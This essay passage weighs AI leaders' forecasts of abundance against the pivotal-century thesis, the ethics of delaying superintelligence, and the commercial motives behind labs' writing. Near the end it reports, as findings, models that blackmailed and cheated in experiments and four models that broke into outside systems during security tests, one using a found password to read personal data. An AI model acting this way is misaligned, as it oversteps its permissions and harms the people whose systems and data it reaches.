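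Altman's proposal for limits largely returns to his 2023 idea of capping how much AI may improve each year. But he has changed his view of alignment. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), his plan was to solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and give it to everyone. In November 2026 he and Brockman wrote that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). If so, developers could complete both steps of the 2025 plan and still leave people unable to control superintelligence.

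## How the abundance argument differs from the pivotal-century thesis

Proponents of the pivotal-century thesis start from nearly the same forecast as the company leaders. They expect AI to take over scientific research and speed it up enormously. But they mostly ask whether this could make humanity's long-run future go permanently wrong, while the company leaders mostly ask how much better it could make life.

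### The thesis in its authors' words

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for the pivotal-century thesis in 2021 in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes. In his account, growth sped up for thousands of years because more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. This loop ended a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra wealth made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do research would restore the loop, because money could buy more AI researchers, whose ideas would earn more money. He calls such a system PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and thinks it more likely than not that someone will build it this century.

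Karnofsky thinks advanced AI could quickly lead to a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for a very long time, and that this civilisation could be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he says this century could determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. He says much of his thinking comes from a few people, including Dario Amodei, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and fellow Anthropic co-founder. Agreement between Karnofsky and Dario Amodei about what AI can do is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

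According to MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that the total existential risk this century is about one in six, and attributed almost two-thirds of it to misaligned superintelligence. That makes the risk from AI roughly one in ten. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still found it credible that AI could improve itself explosively.

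MacAskill distinguishes two reasons for thinking the present is unusually important. On the "Time of Perils" view, which Ord defends, people gained the power to destroy themselves before they had the wisdom to control it, and the danger will fall if they survive the next few centuries. On the "Value Lock-In" view, some technology, most likely superintelligence, will let whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. A locked-in society could be rich and healthy but have a government that nobody could ever remove. The century could therefore go badly even if everything Altman and Amodei promise about prices and medicine came true.

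### MacAskill's doubts about the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill doubts this, at least on his own strict reading, which is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do with a given amount of money or effort at that time.

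His first argument is about probability. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the person is in that group as if they are not. For a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance, the equivalent factor is about three. He adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Someone who concludes that they live at the most important time in history should suspect their reasoning, just as someone who sees a supposedly shuffled pack dealt in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

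MacAskill's second argument is that influence has tended to grow with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and knew nothing of most existential risks, so they would have done better to pass their money on to us. People in 2200 may say the same of us. Money invested at a real return of 5% would also grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so he thinks altruists should generally invest their resources for later use.

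He takes two points on the other side seriously. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can affect everyone, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, there would be 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. He thinks these facts make our time unusually influential but don't single out this century from the next few.

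In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous. The definition is also more demanding than the pivotal-century thesis, which requires only that this century matter more than almost any other. The advice to invest assumes there will be a later time to spend the money. If AI could cause extinction or lock in one group's values by 2040, money saved for 2200 would do no good.

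By 2025 MacAskill was writing with much more urgency. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse see "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. They argue that AI's total capacity for mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, so research will speed up sharply once the two are similar. In 2020 he had called rapid growth the best argument for the hinge of history, while noting signs that growth was slowing. If he now expects a century of progress in a decade, the argument from rapid growth has become much stronger by his own standard.

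### Which premises they share

The pivotal-century thesis depends on only the first two of the four steps in the argument for abundance: the arrival of very capable AI and faster science. It requires weaker versions of both, and the rest of its reasoning is different.

| Premise | Pivotal-century thesis | Abundance argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do most scientific work | Needed, but any time this century will do | Needed, within years |
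| Such AI will greatly speed up science and technology | Needed | Needed |
| Faster science and machine labour will make most goods cheap | Not needed | Needed |
| Nearly everyone will share in the gains | Not needed | Needed |
| The results could last for thousands of years or more | Needed | Not needed |
| The outcome is still open, and people alive now can affect it | Needed | Not needed for the forecast |
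| **Conclusion** | This century will shape the long-run future more than almost any other | Great prosperity for nearly everyone is coming soon |

The conclusions are compatible, and Amodei appears to accept both. The pivotal-century thesis allows AGI to arrive later. If it arrives in 2050, the median date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, Altman and Amodei will have been wrong by decades, but Karnofsky will have been right. The thesis also doesn't depend on how the gains are shared. If a few people kept all of AI's benefits, the abundance argument would fail at its last step, while the century might look even more pivotal.

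The premise about duration is harder to support. Extinction is permanent, but no government or set of values has yet lasted unchanged for even a few thousand years. Defenders of the thesis have to argue that AI would remove the things that ended earlier regimes, such as the deaths of leaders and the dependence on soldiers' obedience. That is plausible, but nobody can test it in advance, whereas anyone can check whether token prices have fallen.

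### Where they part

Altman writes as if prosperity will come by default, with dangers to overcome along the way. Karnofsky doesn't say which outcome to expect by default. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that in many cases people shouldn't expect the big decisions to go well unless they prepare. Even so, Ord's estimate implies a five-in-six chance that humanity gets through the century without an existential catastrophe. Amodei's default varies by subject. He thinks AI will "structurally" improve health and reduce poverty, but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace.

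The essays are mostly about people alive today and perhaps their children. Altman looks ahead to the 2030s, and Amodei to the five or ten years after powerful AI arrives. One online critic of Amodei's essay objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans throughout that period. Amodei partly answers this in his footnotes, where he says that AI will keep improving but that experiments and other physical limits will reduce the effect. That may hold for ten years, but it doesn't tell us what to expect over the next thousand, which are the main concern of the pivotal-century thesis. MacAskill's larger estimate is that a trillion trillion people could live if humanity settled a tiny fraction of the galaxy.

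A reader who doesn't care about the distant future can still take the risk seriously. A one-in-ten chance of losing 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths, as many as now occur worldwide in nearly 14 years. This somewhat overstates the deaths implied by Ord's figure, because some existential catastrophes would leave people alive.

The two arguments also differ on whether society can learn from its mistakes. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman calls society "resilient, creative" and quick to adapt, and expects people to learn from whatever goes wrong. This is a reasonable hope for a badly designed tax or a wave of layoffs, which a government can correct a few years later, but not for extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people could learn fast enough from smaller mistakes. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in ten years, so that the Cuban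 Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote of the real crisis that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

Amodei foresees the same compressed century as MacAskill and Moorhouse, but he writes mostly about the cures it would bring. They focus on the decisions people would have to make during it, faster than any parliament or court is designed to work. Both may be right, since faster science produces more cures and more weapons. But a treaty on a new weapon may be useless if it comes a year late, whereas a delayed cure can still save everyone who is alive when it arrives.

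Some gains could be permanent too. Amodei hopes that democracies can turn an early lead in AI into "a durable advantage", perhaps even an "eternal 1991", meaning a victory like the one in the Cold War, but permanent. He presents this outcome as a success, but it is also a kind of lock-in. Someone who shares MacAskill's worries would ask who could correct the winning coalition if it behaved badly, or if its moral views were as mistaken as those of 1600.

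Altman, Amodei and Karnofsky also want different things from their readers. Altman asks for little beyond patience and a public conversation about limits. Amodei's 2024 essay asks everyone to work toward a world "worth fighting for". Karnofsky issues a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action, because many things people might do could make matters worse. He advises readers to take actions that seem good on almost any view and to put themselves in a position to do more later.

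MacAskill and Moorhouse propose more measures. They want governments to spread datacenters and chip production across several democracies, make it easier for officials to use advanced AI, and start work on laws for digital minds and for property in space. They reject the "all or nothing" view, which holds that everything depends on alignment because an aligned superintelligence could solve all other problems. They argue that some problems will arise before superintelligence exists, and that some solutions will be available only before then. For example, countries might agree now to share power after AGI because none of them knows who will be ahead, but a country that knows it has won will have much less reason to sign.

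By 2026 Amodei had moved much closer to the pivotal-century thesis. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a "rite of passage" that will test humanity, which is almost a restatement of the Time of Perils view. The difference between the two schools is therefore clearer in Altman's blog posts and Amodei's first essay than in Amodei's recent writing.

### The leverage argument

Even the first essay contains a good argument for putting risk first. One of Amodei's reasons for usually saying more about dangers than benefits is to "maximize leverage". The reasoning runs as follows:

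1. Powerful market forces will develop AI and deliver many of its benefits, whatever any one person does.
2. The risks are "not predetermined", and people's actions can greatly change how likely they are.
3. People should put their effort where it changes the outcome most.
4. They should therefore put it mainly into reducing the risks.

Amodei states the first two premises and leaves the third implicit. An example shows how much the argument depends on the first. Suppose AI's benefits are worth 100 units a year, and a research team can either bring them forward by a week or reduce the chance of losing them forever by a tenth of a percentage point. Bringing them forward by a week is worth about 1.9 units. The safety work is worth 0.1 units for every year that the benefits would last, so it is the better choice only if they would last more than 19 years. But if rival companies would have made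 the same advance almost as soon, the team might bring the benefits forward by only a day, which is worth 0.27 units. The threshold then falls to less than three years.

The argument therefore holds even within the five to ten years that the essay covers. It depends only on the claim that extra effort can reduce the risk more than it can increase the benefits, and does not require concern for distant generations or a belief that disaster is likely. Someone who accepts every prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* still has a reason to spend their career on the concerns of Ord and Karnofsky. MacAskill's definition of influence is also based on how much good an extra unit of effort can do, but he uses it to compare periods of history, while Amodei uses it to compare problems.

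Amodei acknowledges a limit to the argument when he says markets will deliver "many (not all)" of the benefits. A cancer drug that Americans can afford is much more profitable than a malaria vaccine. By the same reasoning, some effort should go to benefits that markets neglect. But the argument gives little support to a frontier lab's usual business of producing what customers will pay for.

AI's development is also less clearly inevitable now. If labs can slow down together, as Amodei has since urged, people can change when powerful AI arrives, and they need to know what they would lose by delaying it.

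### "Astronomical Waste" and the price of a year

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that delaying space settlement would lose an enormous number of potential lives, but he then argued that people should accept the delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts the lives that humanity could support if it settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10^13 stars supported ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

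Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, at least for utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth in expectation. Cutting the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, and Bostrom says it is worth even more. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use his phrase for the loss from extinction, though he coined it for the loss from delay.

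The answer is very different for someone who cares only about people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose powerful AI would prevent all of those deaths but might also kill everyone. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives, and cutting the risk of extinction by an amount *d* saves 8.2 billion × *d* lives on average. The delay is worthwhile if

*d* > 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73%.

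People alive today therefore benefit from waiting a year only if the delay reduces extinction risk by at least 0.73 percentage points. On Bostrom's figures, someone who counts all future generations should accept the same delay if it reduces the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

### Testing the calculation

The result depends heavily on what AI would do and who counts.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
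|---|---|
| AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year | 0.73 points |
| AI would prevent half of them | 0.37 points |
| AI would prevent them all, but has a 20% chance of killing everyone first | 0.59 points |
| AI would cure diseases but not slow ageing | About 0.18 points |
| Everyone born in the next 1,000 years counts too | 0.04 points |
| All future generations count | 0.0000001 points |

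The assumption that AI would prevent every death is generous, since some people would still die in accidents and wars. But slow clinical trials make little difference. If cures arrive ten years after powerful AI, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year.

Ageing matters more, because most people who die each year are old. If AI cured their diseases without making them younger, they might gain ten years each, while the average person would lose about 40 to extinction. Counting years of life instead of lives reduces the threshold from 0.73 to 0.18 points. The higher figure is right only if AI could restore old people to youth, so that they had as many years to lose as anyone else. The case for hurrying therefore depends on rejuvenation, the least certain of Amodei's medical predictions.

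The threshold is also much lower even if humans never settle other galaxies. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people will be born in the next thousand years. Counting them equally lowers the threshold to 0.04 points. Caring about descendants only as far as one's grandchildren's grandchildren would also lower it considerably.

Whether an extra year could achieve the required cut depends on how large the risk is and how fast safety research reduces it. If the risk is Ord's one in ten and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains, the first year cuts the risk by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.9, the third by 0.81 and the fourth by just under 0.73. Someone who cared only about living people should then wait about three years. If the risk were 1%, the first year at the same rate of research would cut it by only 0.1 points, and they shouldn't wait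 at all.

The calculation supports Amodei's change of mind in September 2026. If the extra year or two he hoped for halved a 10% risk, the risk would fall by 2.5 to 5 percentage points per year of delay, several times the reduction needed to justify the delay for people alive today. Anyone who rejected such a delay for their sake would have to think that the risk is small, that the extra time would achieve little, or that nobody could carry out the delay.

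### The case for speed

Bostrom (2026) returns to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* from the viewpoint of people who already exist. He compares AI development to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing isn't safe either.

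His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, accidents and other causes would still kill them eventually, but they would live about 1,400 years on average. With a chance *x* that AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

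This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length, though few people would accept a coin toss that would either kill them or double the years they had left. Bostrom's later models allow for such caution, but the value he uses would lower the 97% limit only to about 93%.

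The choice between now and never is also less realistic than the choice of when. For that, Bostrom gives a formula for the launch date that maximises life expectancy. Let *p* be the risk of extinction at the start, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *n* the rate afterwards. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

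or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5%, because a constant death rate of one in 40 gives people an average of 40 more years. But at that rate, 205 million people would die in the first year, over three times the 62 million implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. The world's population is fairly young, so most deaths among people alive today are decades away. The model places many of them in the next few years, so it greatly overstates the harm of a short delay.

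For an AI that starts with a 20% risk, falling by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula recommends a delay of about eight months. With the actual death rate of 0.73%, it recommends nearly 12 years. The right delay is somewhat shorter than that, because people alive today would die at a rising rate as they aged, but it would still be years. The surgery comparison holds after this correction, but a patient who isn't yet very ill has time to look for a better surgeon.

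A better argument for speed holds even for people who count all future generations. For them, delay does little harm only if nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Ord's estimates imply an existential risk of about 6 or 7% this century from causes other than misaligned AI, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove that danger, each year of delay adds 0.07 points of existential risk and is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least that much. That threshold is hundreds of thousands of times the one in *Astronomical Waste*, but only about a tenth of the one for people who care solely about the living.

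The physicist Damon Binder (2021) modelled this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily accepting a few per cent of AI risk could be "a rational gamble for humanity". His conclusion is weaker if AI makes the other dangers worse, for instance by helping people design diseases, because the years after its arrival might then be more dangerous than the years before.

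Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, or push research into military programmes and less cautious countries. Faster chips might accumulate during the pause, making progress explosive once it ended. Governments might also never lift it, and people would lose the benefits for good. These objections apply to particular ways of delaying and don't affect the value of a delay that works, though any government that chooses a delay must also choose a way to enforce it.

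### The case for waiting

The main trouble with the surgery comparison is consent. A heart patient decides about their own life, but a lab that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier date than young, comfortable people. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour a still earlier launch. Wealthy critics of AI should take this argument seriously. But it also means that a child with 70 good years ahead would be risking them largely for other people's benefit.

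People don't always want what the model recommends for them, either. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it "abhorrent" to accelerate AI in present circumstances, and he counts both Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for doing so. He is 58, so under the model he has more reason than most people to hurry. Many people also want their children to thrive and humanity to continue after their own deaths, and counting only their own remaining years leaves out those wishes.

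Bostrom accepts much of this. At the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the interests of future generations too, but set the subject aside because the paper was already long. When a critic objected in the LessWrong comments that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse its moral stance "all-things-considered"; he regards it as one part of a more complicated view. People who give even modest weight to future generations would therefore have to lengthen his recommended delays, perhaps by a great deal.

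His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly, then pausing before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and get help from it. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years. Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a wait of only 60 to 90 days, though it would apply to each new model. So even a paper that ignores future generations can recommend a longer pause than the one Amodei wants governments to require.

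## How commercial interests bear on the claims

The people forecasting when superintelligence will come, and arguing over how long it could be delayed, run companies whose value depends on the answers. Amodei raised this problem himself in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about AI's benefits. He usually says little about those benefits, partly because a company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist. He also thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", traders' slang for recommending an investment you already hold.

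An essay predicting imminent superintelligence and abundance can help an AI company raise money, hire people, win customers and influence the laws and contracts it works under. This gives the company's leaders a motive to make such predictions, but it does not make the predictions false.

### Raising money

On 2 October 2024, nine days after Altman posted *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI announced one of the largest venture funding rounds in history. It raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, roughly double its value that February (Mathews, 2024, *IT'S OFFICIAL*). Thrive Capital put in $1.3 billion and Microsoft about $750 million, in addition to Microsoft's earlier $13 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation* (2024). OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion that year, according to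 CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. Investors therefore valued the company at about 42 times its annual revenue, and the new money would cover about 16 months of losses at that rate. The valuation depended on the future that Altman had described, and OpenAI would soon need to raise more money.

His post probably didn't persuade the investors, though. The Wall Street Journal had already reported in late August that Thrive would lead the round, and investors that large see a company's accounts and product plans. The post was more useful to OpenAI for its argument that the world needs more chips and energy, which the company can't get without help from governments and suppliers.

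*Abundant Intelligence* is tied much more closely to a deal. On 22 September 2025, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a letter of intent for at least ten gigawatts of datacenters, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the datacenters came into use. Altman published the post the next day, and his example about cancer and tutoring used the same figure of ten gigawatts. That day, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank also announced five new American datacenter sites. Altman wrote in the post that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue". The post is best read as an advertisement for a building programme. Altman qualified his remark about cancer with "maybe" and gave no analysis to support it.

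Other essays also appeared close to big announcements, but the labs make so many announcements that some coincidences are inevitable. For example, Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion four months before OpenAI's 2024 round, according to Fortune's *OpenAI raised $6.6 billion to save you* (2024).

| Essay | Date | Company's next large funding or datacenter announcement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age* | 23 September 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion | 9 days |
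| *Machines of Loving Grace* | 11 October 2024 | Amazon invests another $4 billion in Anthropic | 6 weeks |
| *Reflections* | 5 January 2025 | OpenAI and partners launch Stargate, a $500 billion datacenter plan | 16 days |
| *Three Observations* | 9 February 2025 | OpenAI signs an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave | 4 weeks |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | 10 June 2025 | OpenAI and Oracle agree to build 4.5 gigawatts | 6 weeks |
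| *Abundant Intelligence* | 23 September 2025 | Five new Stargate sites | Same day |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | 26 January 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion | 17 days |

If a lab makes eight such announcements a year, 46 days apart, which is roughly OpenAI's rate in this period, an essay posted on a random day has about a 31% chance of falling in the two weeks before one. We should therefore expect about two of the seven essays to fall in that window, and two did. With a three-week window, we should expect about three, and four did. The dates alone are no evidence that the authors timed their essays to raise money. The suspicion about *Abundant Intelligence* depends on its content.

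### Hiring staff and winning customers

Altman's February 2020 post *Hard Startups* argues that a company with a difficult and important goal can hire more easily than one making another photo-sharing app, because talented people want meaningful work. He wrote that people are also more willing to offer such a company advice, partnerships and money. He told founders to find the most ambitious version of their idea and talk about it, though he added that the best recruiting messages are powerful "when true".

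Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025, during a hiring drive and on the same day as Meta's quarterly results. In June Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead a new superintelligence lab. Zuckerberg announced the lab to employees a month before the essay came out. Altman said Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who is already rich needs a reason besides money to change employers, and Zuckerberg offered one by accusing rivals of wanting to automate all valuable work. Meta also sells glasses that pick up what their wearer sees and hears, and Zuckerberg predicted that such glasses would become our main computers.

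Suleyman's essay had a similar purpose. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI that freed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. Nine days later, Suleyman published his plan for "humanist" superintelligence, which invited readers to apply for jobs. He may well fully believe his case for contained systems, but he also needed to explain to potential recruits how Microsoft's new team differed from its partner OpenAI.

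*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its reputation for caution to win business customers. A bank that lets an AI system read customers' accounts has good reason to choose a supplier that worries about the system misbehaving. Amodei's forecasts of job losses can also help sales, since an employer who reads that AI may soon do half of entry-level office work will want to try it before competitors do.

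### Why "Three Observations" has a footnote about Microsoft

When Altman wrote in his footnote that he did not intend to "alter or interpret" OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the contract from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which left room for long legal disputes. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had since agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about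 $100 billion.

The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. A month before the footnote, Altman had written in *Reflections* that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". A lawyer could have quoted such remarks in a dispute, so the footnote was prudent, though Altman called it silly and blamed journalists looking for clicks. The footnote also shows that Altman's definition of AGI had little to do with the contract's. A system that works at human level in many fields would fit his essay, but the contract's definition was tied to $100 billion in profits, and OpenAI was losing $5 billion a year.

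Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI, but the companies would share revenue only until the panel verified it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that nobody had published the panel's criteria or members, which left the decision with the companies that had the most at stake. In February 2026 OpenAI still said publicly that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed. On 27 April the companies fixed the revenue-sharing payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that this ended the AGI clause.

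The end of the clause in April provides a modest test of motives. If OpenAI's leaders had been talking about imminent AGI mainly to gain an advantage over Microsoft, they should have lost interest in the subject after that. They have since written about superintelligence with more urgency, so the clause can't have been their main reason.

### Regulation, and danger as advertising

Critics of the essays' warnings often accuse the labs of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that protect it from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. That October Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, said that large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get laws that would burden their open-source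 competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of much the same. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones, because the cost of complying with a rule often doesn't depend on a company's size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year. If a licence cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay 0.015% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay half of its revenue.

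Whether a rule protects the leading labs depends on how legislators write it. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The limits on frontier models that Altman and Amodei called for in November 2026 would also bind the leading labs first and give everyone else time to catch up. The charge of regulatory capture therefore fits Altman's 2023 licensing proposal best. By May 2025 he was telling senators that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous." He may have sincerely changed his mind or adapted to a government that disliked regulation. In either case, a chief executive's support for a rule in principle is weak evidence of what he will do when legislators are about to pass it.

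Export controls on chips also benefit Anthropic, because they slow its Chinese competitors and Anthropic doesn't sell chips. Amodei would presumably favour them even without this advantage, given what he writes about dictatorships, but evidence from people who don't compete with Chinese labs is a better basis for judging the policy.

Another common criticism is that warnings of danger serve as advertising, because a company that says its product might end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily capable. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel gave the name "criti-hype" to a related habit, in which critics accept a company's boasts and turn them into fears. The suspicion that warnings serve as advertising arose as early as February 2019, when OpenAI withheld its largest language model, GPT-2, because people might misuse it. The decision brought OpenAI enormous publicity,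 and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company five months later. Amodei was a senior researcher there at the time.

The criticism that warnings serve as advertising explains why a lab might not mind giving them, but not why other industries so rarely do the same. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades playing down the harm they caused, although by the same logic a chemical firm could have advertised how much damage its products might do. Frightening people also invites lawsuits and restrictions. And if AI were powerful and dangerous, honest developers would give the same warnings, so the warnings alone can't settle who is right.

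### What Anthropic tells investors

Essays by Anthropic's leaders can be compared with the company's filing to sell shares to the public, since an essay carries far less legal risk. Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential draft of the filing on 1 June, and the public version appeared on 26 October. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement or an important omission in such a document, generally without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

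This liability makes companies careful about promises but gives them little reason to limit their warnings, because a company may have to pay damages for leaving out a risk and loses almost nothing by listing a remote one. Ortutay counts 93 pages about risk out of the 335. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose machines are not generally expected to threaten humanity, used 50,400. The section's length is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its products are.

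The contents are more informative. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that this concern exists "within our organization", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Several of its statements differ in emphasis from Amodei's essays:

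| Subject | Amodei's essays | Anthropic's filing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that builds better AI | A reason to slow down | The core of the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Slowing the frontier | "We must slow the pace" | Mostly something for the whole industry to do together |
| Progress on safety | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures, and tests of alignment may become less reliable |
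| Misbehaving models | Blackmail and cheating in experiments | Similar behaviour, and four models that broke into real outside systems during security tests |

Anthropic says in the filing that it found no sign of those four models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. But one of them used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access and read someone's personal information.

The influence of commercial interests is strongest in the first two rows. In September Amodei cited AI's help in building its successors as a reason for every lab to slow down. Mowshowitz reports that a month later Anthropic was telling investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve self-improving AI. The two positions are consistent only if all the labs slow down together, and Anthropic plans to race if they don't.

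Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so that it could claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. This counts against the theory that talk of danger is mainly a sales pitch, since a sales pitch should be strongest in a prospectus. But Ortutay calls AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, Anthropic's main selling point "in some ways". Both may be right, because a company can advertise its caution without wanting shareholders to dwell on extinction.

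In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing says little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus to cover them. The complaint is fair, but securities law requires a company to disclose only what might hurt its investors, so even human extinction counts only as a risk to the business.

Going public could also change what Amodei is willing to write. Mills expects shareholder pressure to bring Anthropic's commercial ambitions into conflict with its safety commitments. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes some protection against this. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company will elect most of the board, and the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders could not remove Amodei for an essay that lowered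 the share price, but they could sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money and pay staff in shares.

### Reasons to think the authors mean it

Altman and Amodei expressed their main beliefs before they had much to gain from them. Altman was writing publicly about the danger of AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed. That May, he told Elon Musk in an email, later a court exhibit, that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. His private view was much the same as his public one, and the email also shows that he both feared AI and wanted to build it from the start.

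People who don't expect superintelligence soon rarely start companies to build it, so founders of such companies probably believe it is near. This selection also makes their forecasts less reliable. Suppose that AGI is 20 years away, and that a thousand capable people honestly estimate the date, with errors that have a standard deviation of eight years. The ten with the shortest estimates will expect it in less than about a year and a half. If those ten found the leading labs, every lab will have a sincere leader who is badly wrong. A leader's sincerity is therefore not enough to make a forecast reliable. However, this example can't show that today's leaders are wrong, and their recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been better than those of most outsiders.

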